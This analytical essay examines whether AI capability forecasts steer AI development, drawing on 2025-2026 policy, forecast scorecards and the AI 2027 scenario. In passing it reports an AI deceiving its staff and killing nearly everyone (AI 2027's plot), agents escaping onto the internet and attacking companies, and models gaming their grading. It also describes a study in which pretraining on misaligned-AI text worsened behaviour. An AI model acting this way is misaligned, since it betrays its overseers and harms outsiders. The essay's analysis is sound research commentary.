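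Defence ministries set dates because they are customers. In its Strategic Defence Review of June 2025, Britain promised a "digital targeting web" by 2027, which would use AI to help link sensors to weapons. This is a normative forecast of the kind the Air Force made for the C-5A. In its AI strategy of January 2026, the Pentagon tries to avoid forecasting altogether by telling buyers to get the newest commercial models into military hands within 30 days of their public release. Companies develop these models first, so the Pentagon can see what the models can do before it buys them, which the Air Force could not do with the Atlas warhead.

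### Buying and guarding

Few recent government purchases of AI seem to depend on a forecast. In July 2025 the Pentagon signed contracts worth up to $200 million each with Anthropic, Google, OpenAI and xAI, all of which already had models on the market. Politics later mattered more than any forecast of when a capability would arrive. In February 2026 Trump told federal agencies to stop using Anthropic's products after the company refused to let the Pentagon use them for mass surveillance of Americans or fully autonomous weapons.

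Forecasts have done more to shape safeguards. The clearest case is the export controls on advanced chips that the United States imposed on China in October 2022, the month before OpenAI released ChatGPT. Officials expected compute to decide which country led in AI. If the controls worked, they helped prevent the outcome officials feared, and the worry about Chinese AI will look exaggerated, like the demographers' famine warnings for Japan.

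*Trump memo pushes national security agencies to move faster on AI* (DiMolfetta, 2026) describes a June directive that told agencies to work more closely with AI companies and to protect the most advanced models, and the data centres that run them, from foreign adversaries. Aschenbrenner had wanted roughly the same protection two years earlier. By the time of the directive, the models had become far more valuable to steal, so officials could see the need to protect them without his forecast.

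### What officials reacted to in 2026

On 2 June 2026 Trump signed an order asking AI companies to give the government up to 30 days with their most advanced models before release. Cameron (2026), in *Trump's new AI executive order drastically shifts the administration's stance*, treats it as a sharp change of policy. Participation was voluntary, and according to Tech Times' *Trump AI Order Creates Voluntary 30-Day Review Window for Frontier Models* (2026), officials had no power to block a launch. The review covered the models with the greatest hacking ability. The law firm Greenberg Traurig's summary, *White House Issues Executive Order Targeting Frontier AI Models* (2026), also lists measures on cybersecurity and cybercrime.

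That focus suggests that officials were reacting mainly to an ability they had already seen. In April Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview, a model that found thousands of serious flaws in widely used software, and gave access only to organisations that could help fix them. The company had been asking for more government testing since at least March 2025, based on its forecast. The government did run some tests in the meantime, but it formally requested early access only after a model had demonstrated the ability. The order still relies on a forecast, because inspecting future models makes sense only if they are likely to be more dangerous than current ones.

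Ten days later the Commerce Department used export controls to force Anthropic to withdraw its two most advanced models. It let them return on 1 July, according to Lawfare's *The Many Open Questions About the Trump Administration's New De Facto AI Model Licensing System* (October 2026). OpenAI also limited the release of GPT-5.6 at the government's request. The order had disclaimed any licensing requirement, but Lawfare concludes that the result works as licensing in practice. Officials acted here against two models that people were already using. They may have been guessing about who would misuse the models, but they were not relying on a forecast of when a capability would arrive. The government was already in a dispute with Anthropic over military use, so the models' abilities may not have been the only reason it acted.

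CBS News' *Trump administration finalizes AI framework, official says* reported that officials had settled the details of the early-access scheme. By November the administration was refusing to release information about it, according to The Information's *Trump Administration Refuses to Release Information on AI Testing Framework*, so it is hard to tell which abilities officials test for, or whether they use forecasts to choose them.

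The measures on superintelligence, AI far more capable than people, depend more on forecasts, because nobody has demonstrated such a system. On 29 September the White House announced an executive order and an agreement with industry on the subject. *White House unveils 'super intelligence' executive order and industry accord* (Robles, 2026) reports that the vice president stressed working with companies instead of regulating them. That month the United States also announced a dialogue with China and a channel for reporting AI incidents, according to Axios's *U.S. and China agree to 'super intelligence' dialogue amid AI tensions*. An incident channel is also useful for current systems, so even that measure was not purely a response to a forecast.

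Trump and Xi discussed AI again in Shenzhen in November. Catherine Thorbecke's *The AI arms race has a new front* (December 2026) reports that Trump spoke of "joint guardrails" without giving details, and that China's account called for keeping AI under human control. The US Treasury secretary said the leaders had agreed that humans must always be involved in military decisions made with AI, but Voice of America found no such agreement in the written statements released after the talks.

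So the action against existing models took effect at once, while talks about future models have produced few firm commitments. The main exception is the 2022 chip controls. American officials could impose them without the Chinese consent that a superintelligence treaty would need, and the controls covered a product that American companies designed.

### Is this another missile gap?

People who doubt the AI race often compare it with the missile gap. The commission's report is the clearest parallel. The commission's members inferred a rival's intentions from thin evidence, recommended a crash programme, and included someone whose employer might benefit. China's government did announce in 2017 that it wanted to lead the world in AI by 2030, but that is not the same as running a crash project to build AGI.

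But the rival is much easier to check on now. Settling the missile gap debate took satellites and a well-placed spy, whereas Chinese companies let anyone download many of their best models. Anthropic tested DeepSeek's R1 model after its release in early 2025 and reported that the model did not itself have abilities that threatened national security, although it answered most questions about biological weapons. Outsiders can therefore correct an exaggerated claim about these models within weeks, but not one about secret military systems, models that companies keep to themselves, or what Chinese leaders intend.

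The comparison also fails on funding. Only Congress could pay for more Minuteman missiles, so people who wanted them had much to gain from a frightening forecast. AI companies get money from customers and investors, and would be building data centres even if nobody in Washington had mentioned China. The claim that the US is racing China may have more effect on regulation than on funding, for example when a company argues that a safety rule would let China catch up.

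Another difference is that Chinese developers can study American models, and American developers can study the Chinese models that anyone can download, whereas a new American missile did little to help Soviet engineers build theirs. A race forecast that speeds up American companies could therefore speed up Chinese ones too, even if the Chinese government ignores it. Washington can try to slow Chinese companies by restricting their access to chips, but in 1960 it had no way to slow Soviet missile production.

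The Fifth Generation project is a closer precedent. Japan was a commercial rival with an announced plan, and its computers were not secret. The danger was real enough to justify some response, but Roland and Shiman note that American supporters of Strategic Computing later judged that the Japanese had been heading in the wrong direction even before the United States reacted. America's lead over Japan in AI grew during the programme's ten years, as members of Congress who wanted to beat Japan had hoped, but the programme did not deliver the machines they had paid for.

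## Do AI capability forecasts make themselves true?

Officials have mostly acted on AI abilities they had already seen, while companies have spent heavily on abilities they only expected. If that spending makes forecasts come true, the people who control it should forecast better than outsiders. They do, but that could also be because they know more than outsiders.

### Who was right about 2025 and 2026

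Around the end of 2024, a group called AI Digest asked people to forecast the state of AI a year later. Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI progress, reviewed the answers of the 421 participants. They were not typical, since nearly three-quarters had some professional or academic experience in AI, and half expected machines to do every job better and more cheaply than people by 2030.

| Measure | When asked | Median forecast | End of 2025 |
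|---|---|---|---|
| RE-Bench, AI research tasks (1 = human expert) | 0.60 | 1.1 | 1.13 |
| SWE-bench Verified, repairing software | 55% | 88% | 81% |
| Cybench, hacking competitions | 35% | 62% | 82% |
| OSWorld, simple computer use | 24.5% | 60% | 72.6% |
| FrontierMath, very hard mathematics | 2% | 40% | 40.7% |
| Annualised revenue of OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI | $4.7 billion | $16 billion | $30.4 billion |
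| Americans naming technology as the top national problem | about 0.4% | 2% | 0.6% |

Most of the benchmark forecasts were close, but the revenue forecast was only about half the true figure. The survey's starting figure for revenue was several months old, which explains part of the error. With the correct starting figure of about $6.4 billion, people who expected revenue to triple would still have forecast only $19 billion.

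Software repair is the most interesting of the five benchmarks for the question of steering. Some forecasters expected fast progress on it because companies were tuning their models to it, but it was the only one on which the median forecast was too high.

Ajeya Cotra, an AI researcher who finished third in the survey, was also too optimistic about benchmarks and much too pessimistic about revenue. In *Planned Obsolescence*, Cotra forecast that the top score on an index combining dozens of benchmarks would reach 169 by the end of 2026, roughly continuing the existing trend. *The Epoch Brief* of 11 November 2026 put the top score at 174.

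Todd (2026), in *Recent AI progress wasn't overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*, scored 18 months of forecasts, including Todd's own. The general public and superforecasters, people with the best records on geopolitical questions, underestimated progress the most. AI experts also underestimated it, but by less. Company leaders were slightly too optimistic, since what they expected within six months usually took six to eighteen. Superforecasters expected OpenAI and Anthropic to have annualised revenue of $90 billion at the end of 2026, but the two companies passed $100 billion by July.

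The largest miss was in mathematics. In a December 2024 survey, more than 1,000 AI researchers gave a median date of about 2054 for AI to solve an open problem comparable to the Millennium Prize Problems, seven questions that each carry a million-dollar prize. OpenAI announced an AI solution to one of the seven in September 2026. That summer, leading forecasters had put the chance of AI solving one in 2026 at 5%, according to *The AI Forecasting Agenda* (Alexander, 2026). The amateur forecasters in AI Digest's *Timeline of AI forecasts* did better, and in June gave Anthropic alone a 23% chance.

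AI leaders' forecasts look less accurate if they have to come true on time. AI Forecast Ledger's *Every AI forecast, graded against reality* (2026) had settled five prominent predictions by September and marked four as missed. The misses included Elon Musk's forecast of an AI smarter than any human by the end of 2025, and Sam Altman's that AI agents would join the workforce that year. The only hit was a gold-medal score at the International Mathematical Olympiad. Five predictions are too few to give a meaningful success rate, and the site chose famous ones, which tend to be bold.

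### Steering or inside knowledge

Company leaders see new models months before the public does, so they may just be reporting what they know, as the engine specialists did in Project Forecast. They also decide what to train and how much to spend, so they can work towards their own dates. Either explanation would make leaders' forecasts more accurate than outsiders', so greater accuracy doesn't show which explanation is right. The leaders' slight optimism doesn't either, because people set ambitious dates both as targets and to attract investors.

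The outsiders' forecast is a poor choice for B, the counterfactual in the earlier formula. B is when an ability would arrive if companies ignored their own forecasts, whereas outsiders try to predict what will really happen, including the effects of company spending. Suppose outsiders expected an ability in 36 months, a company leader said 6, and it arrived in 12. Setting B to 36 gives a k of (36 − 12) ÷ (36 − 6), or 0.8, which looks like strong steering. But the outsiders' error may show only how little they knew.

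A forecast is more informative when its author controls the outcome in one place but not in others. In March 2025 Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, predicted that AI would be writing 90% of code within three to six months. The Ledger counts this as a miss. But Infobae's *Claude wrote more than 90% of Anthropic's code in September* reports, citing Anthropic's share filing, that the company's model Claude wrote more than 90% of its own code contributions in September 2026. The forecast came true late at Anthropic, where Amodei could direct the staff and they were using their own product. Most other employers are further behind. His control over the company probably helped, though its staff also had the earliest access to the model and understood it best.

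Public trends explain much of the forecasting record, even if forecasts did not steer development and forecasters had no secret information. The people in Epoch AI's survey had no special access, yet their benchmark forecasts were mostly good. Todd attributes many of the misses to guesses halfway between the older, slower trend and the faster one that began in 2024, but the faster trend continued. That trend may, however, partly depend on investors believing in it, as Moore's law did. Open Philanthropy published an analysis of an earlier forecasting tournament in which people underestimated benchmark scores and overestimated the growth of computing power, so at least at that time, expecting more compute did not produce it.

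### The AI 2027 scenario

*AI 2027* is the forecast that critics most often accuse of being self-fulfilling. The AI Futures Project, a small non-profit, published it on 3 April 2025 (Kokotajlo, Alexander and colleagues, 2025). It is a fictional month-by-month account of the near future, with charts. Its lead author, Daniel Kokotajlo, had resigned from OpenAI the year before over safety concerns.

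In the story, an invented American company, OpenBrain, builds AI agents and uses them to speed up its own research. In mid-2026 the Chinese government begins to take the race seriously and pools its companies' work and chips. Early in 2027 Chinese spies steal one of OpenBrain's best models. By the autumn OpenBrain has an AI that outperforms every human researcher, and its staff find signs that the AI is deceiving them. A committee of officials and executives then votes on whether to continue. In one ending it votes to continue because China is only months behind, and the AI eventually kills nearly everyone. In the other it votes to slow down, the company rebuilds its AI in a form people can monitor, and humans survive into an age of great wealth.

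The stated goal of *AI 2027* was predictive accuracy, and its website says it is "not a recommendation or exhortation". The year in the title was the one its authors thought most likely for AGI. Their medians, the dates by which they gave even odds, were somewhat later, and in November 2025 they added a note to say so. In *Eli Lifland on AI 2027* (2026), an interview with the podcast AXRP, Lifland explained that the story's pace had matched Kokotajlo's median when they began writing. The median is later than the most likely year because many things could cause delay. If a market crash, a war over Taiwan and mass protests each had a 30% chance, a story about the most likely course of events would leave out all three. But if they were independent, the chance of at least one would be 1 − 0.7³, or about 66%.

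The forecasts behind *AI 2027* at first moved later. By the end of 2025, Kokotajlo's median was late 2029 for an "automated coder", an AI so useful that a leading company would rather lay off all its human software engineers than stop using it. *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions* (Lifland and Kokotajlo, 2026) found in February 2026 that measurable progress was about 65% as fast as in the scenario. OpenAI's revenue was slightly ahead of the scenario's figure ($20 billion against $18 billion), but company valuations were behind, and the best software-repair score in mid-2025 was 74.5%, compared with 85% in the scenario.

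In April, *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (Kokotajlo, Lifland and Halstead, 2026) moved Kokotajlo's median for the automated coder earlier, to mid-2028, partly because the length of task that AI could complete was doubling about every four months. In August, *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* (Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead, 2026) put the pace of progress at 70% to 90% of the scenario's.

The biggest change came on 10 November. METR, the testing organisation, had estimated that Anthropic was making progress about twice as fast as its historical rate, and guessed that AI accounted for perhaps 80% of the speed-up. Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026), in *Q3.5 Timelines Update*, took this to mean that AI alone was multiplying the pace by about 1.7, a level the scenario did not reach until five months later. They all now expected that an AI able to replace a company's whole research staff would probably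 arrive in 2027, unless someone deliberately slowed development. They gave a 35% to 65% chance of AI able to automate all white-collar work existing before 2028.

Others reading the same evidence were less sure. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Quickly, There's No Time*, put the chance of the AI researcher arriving in 2027 at somewhat below 50%. METR would not have been surprised by a speed-up anywhere from 1.3 to 3 times.

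### Could the story start the race it describes?

Shortly after the scenario appeared, Saffron Huang, who later described herself as a researcher on Anthropic's societal impacts team, argued that trying to predict AI accurately was "highly counterproductive for good outcomes". Reboot's conversation *The Future is Constructed, Not Predicted* records her argument. She complained that the smooth narrative made the outcome feel inevitable and did not show readers where they could intervene. She said predictions can drive events, just as excitement about a start-up attracts the venture capital that makes it win.

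According to Huang, Kokotajlo replied that the authors did not want a self-fulfilling prophecy but did not expect to influence events that much. They planned to publish policy recommendations later, and thought readers would understand those better after seeing where things were heading. Kokotajlo also preferred a broad public conversation to persuading a few powerful people in private. Huang thought the authors underrated their influence and asked why they had not waited until the recommendations were ready. Those recommendations, *AI 2040: Plan A*, came out more than a year later.

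Huang was right about the influence, at least as measured by readers. In a round-up of reactions a few weeks after publishing *AI 2027*, the AI Futures Project reported almost a million visitors and talks at Harvard, the Federation of American Scientists and OpenAI. In May 2025 the vice president, JD Vance, told the New York Times columnist Ross Douthat that he had read *AI 2027*. Asked whether the government could pause AI if it seemed to be getting out of control, Vance said he didn't know, because China might not pause too.

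That answer is close to what Huang feared, because Vance had read a warning about a race and replied with the reasoning that drives it. But he held this view before the scenario existed. In a Paris speech in February 2025, he said that worrying about safety would not win the AI future. The companies had also set their goals by then. The heads of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic had all predicted human-level AI within about five years, and Altman had said that OpenAI was aiming for superintelligence. The scenario cites these statements as its starting point. Nobody has identified a budget, product plan or order that changed because of the scenario.

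The scenario's predictions about governments have also been the least accurate. In August Lifland and colleagues judged that the "China Wakes Up" chapter had not happened, because they would probably have heard if Beijing had merged its AI projects. Two large Chinese news sites, Sina Finance and The Paper, left out everything the scenario said about China when they reported on it, so their readers didn't see its warning about a race. If the scenario had set off a race between governments, we would expect to see the effect in these predictions. The predictions that came true, such as coding agents and soaring revenue, described things companies already wanted for commercial reasons.

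Nardo (2026), in *Forecasting alpha is running out*, finds the same split in Kokotajlo's earlier scenario, *What 2026 Looks Like* (2021), whose technical forecasts held up while its political and cultural ones mostly did not. This pattern is easier to explain by skill at extending technical trends than by the scenario's influence on events, as few people outside AI circles had read it.

### Looking for a world without the forecast

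Chinese developers offer the nearest thing to a foreign air force that skipped the study. They worked under American limits on chips, and DeepSeek said that the final training run of V3, the model behind R1, cost only about $5.6 million, not counting earlier research. R1 appeared in January 2025, about four months after OpenAI previewed its first reasoning model. In December 2026 the best downloadable Chinese model was about three months behind the best American ones, by Sebastian Raschka's calculation in *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?*

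A company can reach the same AI abilities as the leaders with much less money, which weakens the idea that only huge, forecast-driven budgets could have produced them. But Chinese engineers had read the scaling papers and could study American products, and it costs less to reproduce a result that others have shown is possible. Their record is good evidence of how fast abilities spread, but weak evidence of when anyone would have reached them if the leaders had not bet on the trend.

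Some AI abilities, including mathematics and hacking, came earlier than most forecasters expected. The median forecast for hacking competitions in the 2025 survey was 20 points too low, and Anthropic's Mythos model arrived a few months later. Public forecasts can hardly have caused these early results, though private plans may have contributed. Both skills also benefited from general spending on coding and reasoning.

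Other abilities were forecast and funded but still came late. In 2025 companies launched and advertised agents to book trips and manage budgets, but few people used them, as AI 2027 had predicted. The drive to build bigger models also stalled for a time. In February 2026 Lifland and Kokotajlo believed, though they were very unsure, that no leading company had run a training job much larger than the one for GPT-4.5 a year earlier.

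None of this properly tests whether unfunded predictions fare worse, because companies fund nearly every AI capability that anyone forecasts. In the 1960s a historian could at least compare boron with the Mach 6 engine.

Forecasters may eventually be able to estimate directly what would have happened without a forecast. Alexander reports that AI systems now match the best human forecasters on ordinary questions, and distinguishes two harder kinds: conditional questions, which ask how likely one event is if another happens, and causal questions, which ask whether one event brings about the other. For example, if AI abilities tend to arrive early after company leaders predict early dates, the reason may be that leaders make such predictions when their latest models are doing well, in which case the predictions did not cause the early arrival. The Forecasting Research Institute is testing AI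 forecasters on Freeciv, a strategy game in which researchers can reload a saved position, change one thing and watch what follows. In the institute's tests about a year earlier, AI forecasters did significantly worse on conditional questions than on ordinary ones.

### Abilities and their effects

In *The missing quadrant in responses to AI* (November 2026), Sayash Kapoor, Rishi Bommasani and Arvind Narayanan argue that the pace of AI's effects will depend more on human and organisational change than on AI's capabilities. They call AI transformative and expect it to keep improving quickly. They also take seriously the prospect that AI will automate AI research, but don't assume that this leads to superintelligence. They see a "growing chasm" between AI's performance on tasks with checkable answers and its performance on open-ended ones. They want governments to reform institutions and make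 society more resilient.

That gap would help explain which forecasts companies can make come true by spending money. A company can train a model by trial and error on any task that a computer can mark, so it can easily turn a forecast about a mathematics benchmark into a training plan. A forecast that hospitals will reorganise around AI comes true only if thousands of people outside AI companies cooperate. Most forecasters, including Todd, correctly expected AI to have little effect on economic growth and employment by now. In Epoch AI's survey, forecasts about public opinion were too high, even though companies were advertising AI widely.

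AI revenue is the main evidence on the other side. It beat even the forecasts of people who expected rapid progress. AI was also assisting 5.7% of work tasks by the end of 2025, while most of Todd's fellow forecasters had expected 4%. Customers have evidently found ways to use AI without waiting for their institutions to change. But a firm can buy software long before it reorganises its work, so sales can grow quickly while the effects are still slow to appear.

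The policy writer Anton Leicht goes further, arguing that capability itself depends on adoption, because investors will not keep paying for larger data centres unless products succeed widely. The AI Futures Project answered that AI improving itself would need only about a year, and that private demonstrations would keep investors paying for that long. If the group is right, a forecast backed by a private demonstration could attract the funding for the last and most important stretch of development, and outsiders would have little chance to check it.

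### Warnings that hope to be wrong

Paul Christiano, who helped invent the method of training AI on human feedback, told an audience in Toronto in November 2026 that there was a "high risk of an AI takeover within the next three years", according to Forbes Australia's *'Sock puppets'*. The concern is that training rewards models for scoring well rather than for helping people, and that models are learning to game the grading. Mowshowitz reports that Christiano also spoke of a possible takeover within six to twelve months and called for a pause until safety and security are much better.

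Christiano wants to prevent what he forecasts. If companies pause and nothing terrible happens by 2029, critics will say he was wrong, as they did of the demographers who warned Japan about famine. Lifland and colleagues have partly dealt with this problem. Since August they have forecast what will happen if development goes as fast as is technically feasible, so a deliberate slowdown would leave the forecast untested instead of making it false. This is half of RAND's two-date method of 1964. If they also gave a date for a world with a pause, their forecasts could be scored whether or not a pause happened.

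There is little evidence so far that warnings slow development. *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, a book by Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares, became a bestseller in September 2025, and a congressman held it up in the House in January. A year after publication, a post with the same title by Yudkowsky, So8res (Soares's username) and Sabien (2026) reported that Anthropic had since found that its model could hack at the level of a nation state, and that OpenAI's agents had escaped onto the internet and attacked other companies. OpenAI suspended some of its training in July in response to what its agents had done.

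Companies' own safety rules offer a more direct example of a warning leading to action. In 2023 OpenAI published a framework for rating its models' dangers and committed to specific actions at each level. In 2025 it raised its rating for biological and chemical risk to "high" and added safeguards. The forecasters in Epoch AI's survey had given that increase only a 30% chance. OpenAI still released the models. The safeguards may have prevented harm, but nobody can say how many attacks would have happened without them.

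Warnings about AI may also have sped up its development. Altman wrote in February 2023 that Yudkowsky, who had been warning about AI for two decades, had done more than anyone to accelerate human-level AI. He credited Yudkowsky with interesting many people in the subject, helping DeepMind get funding and being critical to the decision to start OpenAI. Altman may have been teasing a critic, but the claim has some support. OpenAI's founders feared leaving the technology to Google, and Anthropic's founders left OpenAI largely because they worried about safety. Both companies now compete to build the technology their founders had been warned about.

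The newest warnings are reaching people who have their own reasons to race. Croxton (2026), in *‘I was seriously wrong’*, reported the shortened forecasts in Defense One, a news site for the American defence community. A general who reads there that superintelligence may arrive next year could conclude that the United States should stop, or that it should get there before China. In *AI researchers debate what we should do next*, a discussion Patel (2026) published in November, Kokotajlo put the chance of AI surpassing every human expert before 2029 at more than 50%, while Ege Erdil, a long-standing sceptic of fast timelines, put it at about 20%. But they agreed that the United States should stop antagonising China if it will eventually need a treaty.

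Whether people act on a warning also depends on who delivers it. Mowshowitz points out that Anthropic and OpenAI had been describing their faster pace for months, but that many forecasters changed their minds only when METR measured it.

### When the forecast is in the training data

Training data for AI systems can also include forecasts about those systems. Language models are trained on text that includes news stories, fiction and research papers about machines that deceive people, and a model might learn from them how an AI is supposed to behave.

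In *Alignment Pretraining*, Tice, Radmard and colleagues (2026) tested whether text about AI affects how a model behaves. They trained several 6.9-billion-parameter models from scratch, varying how much text about well-behaved or badly behaved AI each one read. Adding artificial documents about misaligned AI, meaning AI that acts against its users' or makers' wishes, made a model behave noticeably worse. Adding documents about well-behaved AI cut the model's misalignment score from 45% to 9%. Later training to make the models helpful assistants weakened both effects but didn't remove them.

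The researchers could observe the counterfactual by training one model with the extra text and another without it. No historian of the C-5A or the missile gap has had evidence of this kind.

The result gives some support to the claim that gloomy stories about AI can be self-fulfilling, though through a mechanism Huang did not mention. But it does not show that AI 2027 has made any model worse. The researchers added their documents in bulk, whereas a single scenario is a tiny part of the text on the internet, and their models were small by current standards. Developers could also leave the worst stories out of their training data or add better ones, and Tice and colleagues recommend that they consider such measures alongside their work on capabilities.

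The experiment measured how models behave, not what they can do. Training a model on many descriptions of scheming machines gives it examples to imitate, but training it on predictions that AI will soon solve a famous problem does not make it better at mathematics. To make itself true, a capability forecast still has to influence the people who decide what to build and pay for.
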